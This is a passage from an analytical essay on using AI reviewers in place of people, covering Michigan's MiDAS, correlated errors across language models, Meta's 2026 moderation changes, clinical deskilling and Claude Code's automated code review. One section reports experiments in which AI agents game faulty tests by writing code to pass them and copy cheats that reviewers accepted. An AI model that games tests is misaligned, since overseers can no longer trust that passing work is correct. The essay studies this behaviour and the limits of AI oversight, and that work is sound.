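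Most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. The software had therefore often identified a real overpayment but mislabelled it as fraud, which carries penalties. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), a case before the Supreme Court of Michigan, claimant Grant Bauserman had received a demand for $19,910. The agency took his tax refund while his protest was unresolved, then declared its findings void and returned the money. The court allowed him and another claimant to sue for damages.

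MiDAS also relied on averaging. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers an earlier stage of the review, after the agency had examined about half of the cases in which staff had taken part. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had spread a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that they were working while claiming benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

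Investigators may have caught some of the computer's mistakes, which would help explain why their cases were reversed less often, but the software may also have sent them stronger cases. An investigator who accepts averaged wages as proof of work will still repeat the computer's error, so human review is not an independent check when reviewers must rely on the same faulty rule.

### What carries over to language models

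A language model could have read a payslip or a letter explaining that a job had ended in June, and it might have detected that the average was misleading. But if the policy required it to treat averaged income as proof of a debt, a model that followed the policy would have reached the same wrong result.

The organisational failures carry over more directly. Both systems made decisions faster than people could challenge them, and the people affected had to prove them wrong. In Australia, as in the cartoon case, officials corrected individual decisions without fixing their shared cause.

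Language models can also make mistakes harder to find in advance. Government lawyers could see the problem with averaging by reading the Robodebt proposal, before anyone received a letter. But if a language model treats people who report threats as people who make them, the policy may show no sign of it, so someone has to find the pattern in the verdicts. The pattern may also be inconsistent, because a model can get one post wrong and a slightly reworded version right. This limits how far the error spreads but makes its cause harder to identify.

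### Arbitrary decisions applied everywhere

Averages also hide who bears the errors. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that a single arbitrary decision need not wrong the person it affects. An employer who rejects a good applicant for a silly reason has made a mistake, but the applicant can try other employers, who will have different criteria. The moral problem arises when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because the same person may then be rejected everywhere for no good reason.

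Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten firms. If each firm independently rejects 10% of them by mistake, the firms will make about 1,000 wrongful rejections, but the chance that all ten reject any particular applicant is one in ten billion. Now suppose all ten firms adopt one system that wrongly rejects only 5% and always gives the same answer. The number of wrongful rejections falls to 500, but the same 50 people are rejected by all ten firms.

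A regulator who looked only at error rates would see an improvement. Common fairness tests might also miss the problem, because a system can make errors equally often for men and women while failing the same individuals every time.

The argument is strongest when the opportunity is important and alternatives are few. It is weaker when the shared system blocks an advertisement that the seller can easily post elsewhere. It also depends on how similar the institutions' systems are. If models from different companies made unrelated mistakes, using several of them would restore much of the protection that varied human judgement provides.

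### How far language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to standard test questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies have disclosed no direct relationship between the models. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so replacing weak models with better ones may reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones more alike.

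A panel of models therefore provides less protection than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

9 / [1 + (9 − 1) × 0.391] ≈ 2.18.

The term in brackets also increases the variance in the earlier formula. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The mistakes also leaned towards false findings of a contradiction, which made up just over half of the wrong labels on those 51 items.

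### Appeals to the same model or a similar one

An appeal helps only if the second reviewer can catch the first one's mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied what happens when two models judge the same claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong at a rate of

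*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

The same formula applies when one model blocks an acceptable post and another reviews the appeal. Suppose each model wrongly blocks 10% of acceptable posts and everyone affected appeals.

| Correlation between their errors | Acceptable posts that stay blocked | Wrongful blocks that the appeal corrects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
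| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

If the same model reviews the appeal with the same information, the correlation between its errors in the two reviews will be close to 1. Random variation might reverse a few borderline decisions, but a user whose post falls under a misread clause will usually lose again. New information could change the result if the appeal form lets the user supply it.

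The two middle rows use correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured, 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family. The researchers tested the models on factual claims, not content moderation, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity using simple classifiers called probes.

Choosing a model from another family helped much less than the table implies. With one kind of probe, pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another kind, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. The table holds each model's own error rate constant, but a different model may also be less accurate, which can cancel the benefit of its independence. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. An operator choosing a second model for appeals should therefore test it on cases that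 the first one got wrong, rather than rely on a different brand name.

### When agents copy an accepted violation

Errors can spread beyond the reviewers, because a mistaken approval can change how the agents under review behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but they were told not to cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

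In one experiment, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier work, which labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Working alone, agents based on the same model cheated 7% of the time.

Seeing a cheat accepted influenced other agents, but so did seeing how to cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled as rejected. A reviewer can therefore catch almost every violation without stopping violations from spreading, if other agents can read the rejected work.

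Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

The effect did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, but the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. The results show that one wrong approval can lead to many more violations, which a reviewer's miss rate on separate test cases would not reveal. They do not show how often such a chain would start in ordinary work, because every task involved programming with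 a faulty test and most experiments began with a planted cheat.

### When a shared error can be corrected at once

Defenders of AI review can reasonably reply that a shared error may be easier to find than a thousand unrelated ones, and that a single change can correct it everywhere. The cartoon case partly supports this, since 210 successful appeals about one image make an obvious pattern, and deleting one entry from the bank was enough to stop further removals. Inconsistent asylum decisions have no equivalent remedy, because hundreds of judges would have to change how they decide.

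This advantage depends on someone detecting the error. People who lose something can complain, as users do when Meta wrongly bans their accounts, but many never do. In Michigan, appeals settled only 4,955 of the 67,739 fraud cases, about 7%. Wrong approvals are reported even less often because the person who benefits has no reason to complain, so an operator has to sample cases to find them.

Gorbett and colleagues tested a check that needs no human labels. It presents a claim and its opposite separately to two models. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. In the models' written answers, the check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It cannot detect a shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

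Once a pattern of errors emerges, somebody must trace it to its cause and have the power to change it. Robodebt's critics had identified the fault years before the government stopped using the formula. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal rulings. It also recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes early tests of a "hygiene sweep", which would use appeals to find common causes of wrongful removals.

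Robodebt notices reached as many people in four weeks as the earlier manual reviews had in four years, so even a correction that was quick by government standards could come after tens of thousands of wrong decisions. Repayment cannot undo all the harm done to someone while a false debt stands.

Finally, the correction has to reach every place the error has spread. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022) pointed out in its comment on the cartoon case that Meta also takes part in a database of image fingerprints shared between companies. If a wrong entry spreads through that database, one company's correction may not help users elsewhere. Agents can also keep acting on what they have already seen. When Vaid added a line to the shared record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so most agents still cheated.

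## Meta's replacement of human reviewers in 2026

Meta's changes in 2026 are the largest current test of premise 4, that an AI reviewer's mistakes are no worse than those of the people it replaces. Meta reports that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. But *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking the company to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

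The complaints are compatible with Meta's figures, since a system can be better on average and still ban many people wrongly, and some of the disputed bans came from older software. But the figures do not establish premise 4, because they do not show which mistakes became rarer or who is still affected by them.

### What Meta announced and what followed

Meta had used AI for years to detect spam and abuse, and had also paid people at firms such as Accenture to review posts, as Bloomberg reported. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems "over the next few years", but only once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. It would then rely less on outside contractors.

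Meta also said that people would "continue to play a key role" in its most critical decisions, and gave appeals of disabled accounts as an example. This could mean that a person reads every such appeal, or only that staff design and audit the software that decides them. A user whose appeal never reaches a person therefore can't show that Meta broke this commitment.

In June, the Financial Times reported that the change was happening faster than planned. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of that report, cites four people familiar with the matter. They said that language models had taken over about 50% of human review requests this year, and that human review of some types of content might fall by more than 90%. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) gives the end of the year as the target date.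 Besides accuracy, Meta has a financial reason for the change, which could save it billions of dollars a year.

These percentages are shares of the cases that Meta would previously have sent to a person, not of all its moderation decisions. They are also not shares of jobs, although the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, implies that they are.

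Meta also laid off 8,000 employees and moved another 7,000 to AI work, according to Guardian Liberty Voice's *Meta Reassigns 7,000 To AI Teams* (2026). Those totals cover the whole company and don't show how many moderators left, but Constantin reports that some of the people laid off had judged accounts and handled appeals.

### Wrongful bans and automated appeals

In March, Meta told Camille Hanson that it had flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion because she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She and her husband used the accounts to run an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. The New York Times published her story in July, along with others like it.

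Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts for alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened.

Rodney's case shows a kind of mistake that an accuracy test could miss. If the hackers posted prohibited material, the software may have classified it correctly and then punished the victim of the hack. A test that measured only whether the material broke the rules would count that as a success. To correct the mistake, someone had to consider evidence about who controlled the account.

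Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. If so, those bans are not evidence against the new systems, but they still show what can happen when software makes a serious mistake and the appeal fails to correct it. Meta's 13% figure does not resolve that problem, because it is a comparison of the new systems with people, not with the older tools.

Complaints about automated bans also predate the March announcement. The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes false accusations of child exploitation that year. Meta acknowledged some errors but denied that the problem was widespread.

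On 24 September 2026 Jasmine Ault, who lives in Toronto, found that Meta had shut down her accounts, including a Facebook profile she had kept for 20 years. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News, says that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal. She could reach only chatbots, and Meta never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken. The speed suggests that no person considered her appeal in any depth, but it does not show whether an old tool, a new one or a person made the original decision. Without a stated reason, nobody outside Meta can judge whether the ban was correct.

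The number of complaints is also a poor guide to the error rate. Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, writes that Meta disables billions of accounts every year (*Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*). If one ban in 10,000 were wrong, every billion bans would include 100,000 mistakes. That would be enough for a petition and many online forums, even though 99.99% of the bans were right. The complaints are good evidence that many people cannot get a satisfactory explanation or appeal, but they don't show whether wrongful bans have become more common since March.

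### The Oversight Board's first decision on an account

On 4 June, between the announcement and the Times report, the Oversight Board published its first decision on a permanent account ban. *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face.

The Board upheld the ban because of those threats, and agreed that Meta was right to remove three other posts. Meta's internal experts had banned the account after the journalist complained to employees she knew, so the case did not test an AI system's judgement about whom to ban. Meta's main failure was that it did not review either threat promptly. The Board noted that a victim without such contacts would have had no recourse.

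The Board also criticised the rules. Meta listed different thresholds on two of its pages for when a user could be blocked from creating content for 30 days: five strikes on one and ten on the other. On Instagram, Meta had no penalty between blocking live broadcasts and a permanent ban. For the most serious violations, it told reviewers to consider factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which the Board thought broad enough to produce unjustifiably different outcomes. The Board wanted more detailed guidance that still left room for context, since too much prescription could lead to "a robotic analysis". Premise 3 does not account for this problem.

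More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many came from users who said that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, apparently without any human involvement. The Board called these accounts anecdotal, but it responded with principles for automated decisions:

- An appeal is not effective if it puts the same inputs through the same automated process.
- Users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal, and should keep access to the platform's justification for the ban.
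- Platforms should prioritise human review in edge cases, especially where a single violation can lead to a permanent ban.
- Platforms should tell users what part automation played in the review and the penalty.

The Board encouraged platforms to use advances in AI to make reviews more accurate, and it didn't say that a person must decide every appeal. Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered guiding principles to the whole industry rather than formal recommendations to Meta. It said it expected to make recommendations in later account cases. According to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026), Meta said it would respond in two months.

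For now, the Board offers no remedy to someone in Hanson's position. McConnell explains that it has no mandate to take users' complaints about lost accounts, but Meta can refer cases to it. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), published on 2 December, announces a new referral, still undecided. Meta had banned an Instagram account that used a photograph of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders as its profile picture and a racial slur in its name. A human reviewer found the violation after two users reported the account, so people were still making some of these decisions in February 2026.

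### Election errors and the employees' account

In October the Oversight Board's co-chairs criticised Meta for two mistakes involving prominent political accounts. Meta had wrongly acted against the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, and had restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, under its fraud policies. The Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the No Kings error, and that the company should have escalated Lula's case to expert reviewers.

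Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technological glitches. The Board did not attribute either mistake to the new AI systems. These cases are better evidence that Meta failed to get important decisions to the right people, which would be a problem with any software.

In November, Meta employees gave the Guardian a much broader account of what had gone wrong. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) relays their claims that the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. One employee repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem before discovering that those teams no longer existed. Another said that even people who knew someone at Meta had trouble reaching anyone who could help.

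The size of the cuts to these teams is uncertain. Dupré writes that some have half or two-thirds of their former staff, but bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that layoffs cut some teams *by* half or two-thirds, which would leave as little as one-third.

Employees can see failures that users can't, such as a disbanded escalation team, so their account deserves some weight. However, they gave no error rates, and people who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may notice the new system's failures more than its successes. Meta said any claims that it enforces rules based on political affiliation are baseless, and pointed to its tests and to users' ability to appeal.

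According to the same reports, Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times the earlier monthly rate. The increase could come from more takedowns or more people knowing where to report them. The count also doesn't separate wrongful takedowns from justified ones.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves open

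Meta's fullest statement, as Dupré quotes it, is that "on average these systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans" when they enforce its rules. The reduction is relative. If people are wrong in 5% of decisions, the AI systems are wrong in 4.35%, not in none. The 5% is an assumption, because Meta hasn't given the human error rate behind its comparison. Over a million decisions, errors would fall from 50,000 to

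1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.87 = 43,500.

If the AI systems make over about 15% more decisions than people did (1 / 0.87 ≈ 1.15), total errors rise despite the lower error rate. The number of decisions could easily grow that much, because AI review is cheaper and Meta says it now covers the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. But Meta has also been concentrating its proactive enforcement on the most severe violations, which could reduce the number of decisions.

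The meaning of "mistakes" also matters. Suppose a set of posts includes 1,200 violations. Human reviewers remove 900 violations and 100 acceptable posts, for a total of 1,000 removals, and miss 300 violations. The AI systems find 10% more violations, or 990, and miss 210. The number of acceptable posts they remove depends on what the 13% refers to.

| What falls by 13% | Acceptable posts removed by people | Acceptable posts removed by AI |
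|---|---|---|
| The number of wrongful removals | 100 | 87 |
| The share of removals that are wrongful | 100 | 94 |
| Wrongful removals and misses added together | 100 | 138 |

In the last row, total mistakes fall from 400 to 348 while wrongful removals rise by 38%. Meta's wording fits the first two rows better but doesn't rule out the third.

An average can also conceal worse results for some users. Suppose 200,000 of the million decisions in the earlier example concern posts in less widely spoken languages, and people make mistakes in 5% of decisions in every language. If the AI systems make 28,000 mistakes in the other 800,000 decisions (3.5%) and 15,500 in these (7.75%), the total is still 43,500, but speakers of those languages would face 55% more mistakes than before. This would fit both Meta's figure and its employees' complaints.

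The total can also hide how severe the mistakes are. If the AI systems avoided 7,000 mistaken removals of individual posts but added 500 wrongful permanent bans, the total would again be 43,500. Fewer mistaken removals for other users would do little for someone who lost their livelihood to a ban.

Meta's March test results suggest that performance varies greatly by type of violation. On adult sexual solicitation, the new systems found twice as much violating content as human review teams and reduced the rate of mistakes by more than 60%, far better than the later average of 13%. If that average included solicitation and Meta measured mistakes in the same way, the systems must have reduced mistakes by less than 13% across the remaining categories combined, and may have done worse than people on some.

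The scam results are strong evidence that Meta's systems benefit users, even if they never prevent a wrongful ban. Meta says that the systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and that one tool cut views of ads containing scams and other serious violations by 7%. The systems could also connect signs of an account takeover that looked harmless individually, such as a new location followed by a changed password. But the results don't include the number of legitimate accounts and ads that the systems blocked, so they don't show how much harm came with these benefits.

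### What Meta already publishes

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram was removed incorrectly. Almost all of that content was never removed, so the percentage would be small even if removals were often wrong. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* gives more useful numbers for the third quarter of 2025. Removals were correct more than 90% of the time on Facebook and more than 87% of the time on Instagram, but at least 52.7 million removals across the two platforms were wrong.

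These figures cover content, so they don't measure how often Meta bans the wrong account. They also predate the March rollout. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. One fault affected many decisions, as in the Colombian police cartoon case.

Measurements also depend on who decides the right answer. Meta reports that the apparent prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% after it changed how reviewers were trained and how they worked, which affected how they labelled samples. That shift is much larger than the 13% difference between people and AI. Meta now plans to use AI to help measure prevalence as well. If the measuring and enforcing systems miss the same violations, the statistics will not include them.

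### Data that would settle the dispute

The Board has asked platforms to publish the number of accounts they disable, broken down by rule, region and language, and to separate bans for a single serious violation from bans for accumulated strikes. These figures would show where bans are rising, but not how many are wrong. In October the Board's co-chairs complained that Meta still had no public metrics for transparently evaluating how effective its enforcement is.

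Figures on reversals would help only if Meta also published how it decides appeals. If the same software reviews its own decisions, a low reversal rate may mean the appeals process is missing errors. Meta would need to publish the share of appeals that a person reads, how long that person spends on each and how often the result changes. It could also record whether an old tool, a new system or a human reviewer made the original decision, so that outsiders could test its explanation of the five bans.

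The best evidence would be an independent audit of a random sample, including posts and accounts that Meta left alone. People who know the relevant language would judge each case without seeing the original verdict. The auditors would then compare the new systems, the older tools and ordinary human reviewers on the same cases, reporting wrongful removals, wrongful bans and misses separately.

Such an audit would have to be large. If the true error rates were 5% for people and 4.35% for AI, and each reviewed a separate random sample of cases, auditors would need roughly 16,500 cases per sample for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need similar numbers for each language or type of penalty they wanted to compare. That is a lot of work for an outside researcher but a tiny fraction of what Meta reviews. If Meta also published its total number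 of decisions before and after the change, auditors could tell whether a lower error rate had meant fewer people wrongly punished.

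## What people learn and notice by doing routine review

Premise 5 is that nothing else of value happens when people review routine cases. Suppose a moderator spends six months checking posts that users reported as spam. She learns to tell a clumsy advertisement from the first step of a scam. She notices that the rule against cold promotion keeps catching charity appeals. Over lunch, she and her colleagues work out that several banned sellers are the same person. If a new instruction leads moderators to punish honest users, she will see the results early and can complain.

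An AI reviewer could give the same verdict on every one of those posts without any of this happening. Premise 5 is therefore false as stated, but it is harder to know how much an organisation loses, because counting wrong verdicts doesn't measure that loss. The best evidence is about skill, and it is mixed. The people who stop doing the work also benefit, and some moderators benefit a lot.

### Why the hardest cases need practice on easy ones

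*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that automation weakens the skills operators need when it fails, with examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the system and be ready to take over. But people lose skills they don't use. They recall knowledge less easily when they seldom need it, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. So when the system fails, an operator who is out of practice must handle an unusual fault that demands more skill than normal.

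The decline in skill may stay hidden for years. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. She also argued that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

The argument is weaker for review than for running a plant or flying a plane, partly because a person deciding an appeal against a ban can usually take an hour, while a pilot may have seconds. But knowledge of ordinary cases still matters. A moderator who sees only escalated accounts has little idea how an innocent small business behaves, and may find a burst of identical messages suspicious when the business is only advertising a seasonal sale.

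*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, in which people lose an ability they already have, from never-skilling, in which they don't acquire it because AI does the work they would have learned from. An organisation that automates routine review may not discover never-skilling among its new staff until the experienced staff, who learned on routine cases, leave.

### The study of endoscopists in Poland

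The most cited measurement of deskilling by AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

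The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

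The study was observational, and something else may have changed when the centres introduced AI. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed almost twice as many of the procedures under study in the second period, so the doctors may have been busier or the patients different. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which would be expected if those rates had been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

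Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may have searched less carefully because they had grown used to waiting for the software to mark something. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was helping. If attention is the cause, the decline could appear within weeks and reverse quickly.

A later trial in Norway fits that explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The outcome was the share of patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

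| | Before AI | With AI | After AI's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its own starting point once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The Norwegian trial tested doctors after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the trial was not an exact replication. It also had limited power to detect a lasting effect in the less experienced group, three of whom performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have masked some loss of skill.

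A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at a single centre also found no decline in unaided detection, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). Doctors who were good at finding adenomas at the start improved. The research team included developers of the software. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues suggest that doctors may redirect their attention to other parts of the examination when AI takes over one part (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025, a letter about the Polish study). They still recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their Polish study as hypothesis-generating.

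These results don't establish that AI assistance causes lasting deskilling in experienced people. They are less reassuring about AI reviewers, because the doctors all kept performing colonoscopies, whereas a moderator whose queue is handled by AI gets no practice. None of these studies tested the effect of stopping practice completely.

The Polish data also show how comparisons between machines and people can mislead. After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used it and 22.4% when they did not. A comparison confined to that period would favour AI, although both rates were below the 28.4% recorded beforehand. A test of an AI reviewer could mislead in the same way if the human reviewers had already come to rely on AI.

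An organisation can check whether its staff are losing skill by testing them every few months, without AI help, on hard cases with known answers. Otherwise, it may not notice the loss until staff handle an emergency badly.

### How the Claude Code team reviews its own software

Software teams have gone further than hospitals in removing people from routine review. Anthropic's Claude Code team, for example, has moved most of its code reading to machines. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang 2026, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt), the team made this change because Claude writes about 90% of the product's code, and reading every line at that volume had become close to impossible.

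Before anyone submits a change, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change without having seen the conversation that produced it. After submission, standard automated tests run on several platforms. A group of agents then looks for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each suspected bug is real. A separate review looks for security problems. A failed test or an unresolved finding from either review stops the change from going live.

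A classifier then estimates how risky the change is and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Some parts of the code always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a critique by a developer who runs a similar process, lists billing and the software that installs updates among them. Approved changes go through the tests again alongside other recent work. Anthropic's employees try the changes first. The changes then reach customers gradually, and the team can switch off a faulty feature.

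The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author, with no increase in incidents or in changes that later have to be undone. From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share later undone fell by more than 40%.

This is good evidence that the team did not trade quality for speed in any obvious way. The number of reverts may still have risen. If merged changes had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, there would have been

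2 × 0.6 = 1.2

times as many reverts as before. The comparison also has no control group, so better models or a shift towards smaller changes could explain part of the improvement.

paddo's main objection is that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude, so all the votes may share a blind spot. In paddo's own logs, models from other companies carried out 51 reviews of code that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. Those figures are rough. Some changes went through several of these reviews, so the serious bugs came from only about 10 changes, and one troublesome change accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some of the code had also changed since Claude reviewed it. The errors that models share are a problem for the verdicts, though, and a second model would not restore what colleagues used to learn from reading each other's work.

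### The understanding that colleagues share

Wang et al. acknowledge this second function, writing that code review finds problems and also builds "shared context and codebase understanding across the team". Osmani had made the same point in June in *Agentic Code Review* (2026), where he describes colleagues learning how a system fitted together as a side effect of reading each other's changes. Because nobody designed review to do this, teams can easily lose this benefit without deciding to.

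Some teams seem to be losing what people learn from routine review by skipping some reviews. Osmani cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3% as teams went from low to high use of AI. He attributes this to reviewers who couldn't keep up, and he cautions that Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work, has a commercial interest in the subject.

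Anthropic's expectations have changed quickly. In an earlier account published by O'Reilly, engineers still had to understand every line an agent wrote, "for now", partly so they could respond quickly to incidents. By October, the Claude Code team was saying that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's guide *Running an AI-native engineering org* says that engineers who wanted to understand some code used to find the person who wrote it, but now ask Claude first.

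There is a good case for this. No one ever understood all of a large project, and the colleague who wrote a piece of code may have left or forgotten the reasons for it. Claude can explain any part at any hour. Osmani adds that a developer working alone on a new project with no users has no team to share knowledge with, so they lose nothing in this respect.

In *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, the blogger claudenews (2026) raises a doubt shared by practitioners. claudenews argues that a team can get by most of the time without fully understanding its code, but will sometimes need to, and that if Claude both writes and explains the code, the team needs some way to notice when a confident explanation is wrong. The post is an anonymous opinion with no data behind it, but the problem is real. An engineer who knows the code can spot a false explanation, and that knowledge comes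 partly from reviewing.

Reverts and incidents cannot measure this loss. A revert records that someone noticed a fault and undid the change, so reverts miss faults that nobody has found and faults that an engineer repaired with a further change. They also don't show how many people could have explained the code. June to September is also too short a period to reveal the loss, because the engineers on duty that summer may have learned much of the system in the years when people read more of it. They may be in the same position as Bainbridge's first generation of operators.

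If shared understanding is declining, engineers will probably take longer to diagnose unfamiliar faults, especially when Claude's first explanation is wrong, and more of them will probably be unable to predict what a change will affect. A team could test this by running a practice incident without consulting Claude. With normal staff turnover, a serious loss of understanding might take several years, or less on a young product whose code changes as fast as this one's.

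### How a policy's faults come to light

Someone has to apply a policy to real cases to discover what its writers overlooked. For example, a moderator who keeps having to remove charity appeals under a rule meant for spam has found a fault in the rule. Bainbridge similarly argued that operating procedures can't cover every possibility, so managers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on those operators to handle whatever the instructions leave out.

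If two moderators disagree on 3% of cases under most rules but on 30% under one, that rule is probably unclear. Replacing them with a single consistent AI reviewer removes this evidence without making the rule clearer.

An operator can deliberately rebuild some of this feedback. Running two different models on the same posts shows where they interpret a rule differently, as Gemma and Qwen did in the Bluesky study. An AI reviewer can also record the rule behind every verdict, which gives policy writers far more data than a moderator's memory. People can also learn by watching the reviewer. According to paddo, after one change to Claude Code went through more than 50 rounds of AI review overnight, the team limited the reviewer to three rounds, after which the author has to rethink the change. The team also turns each past incident into a test for any change to the reviewer.

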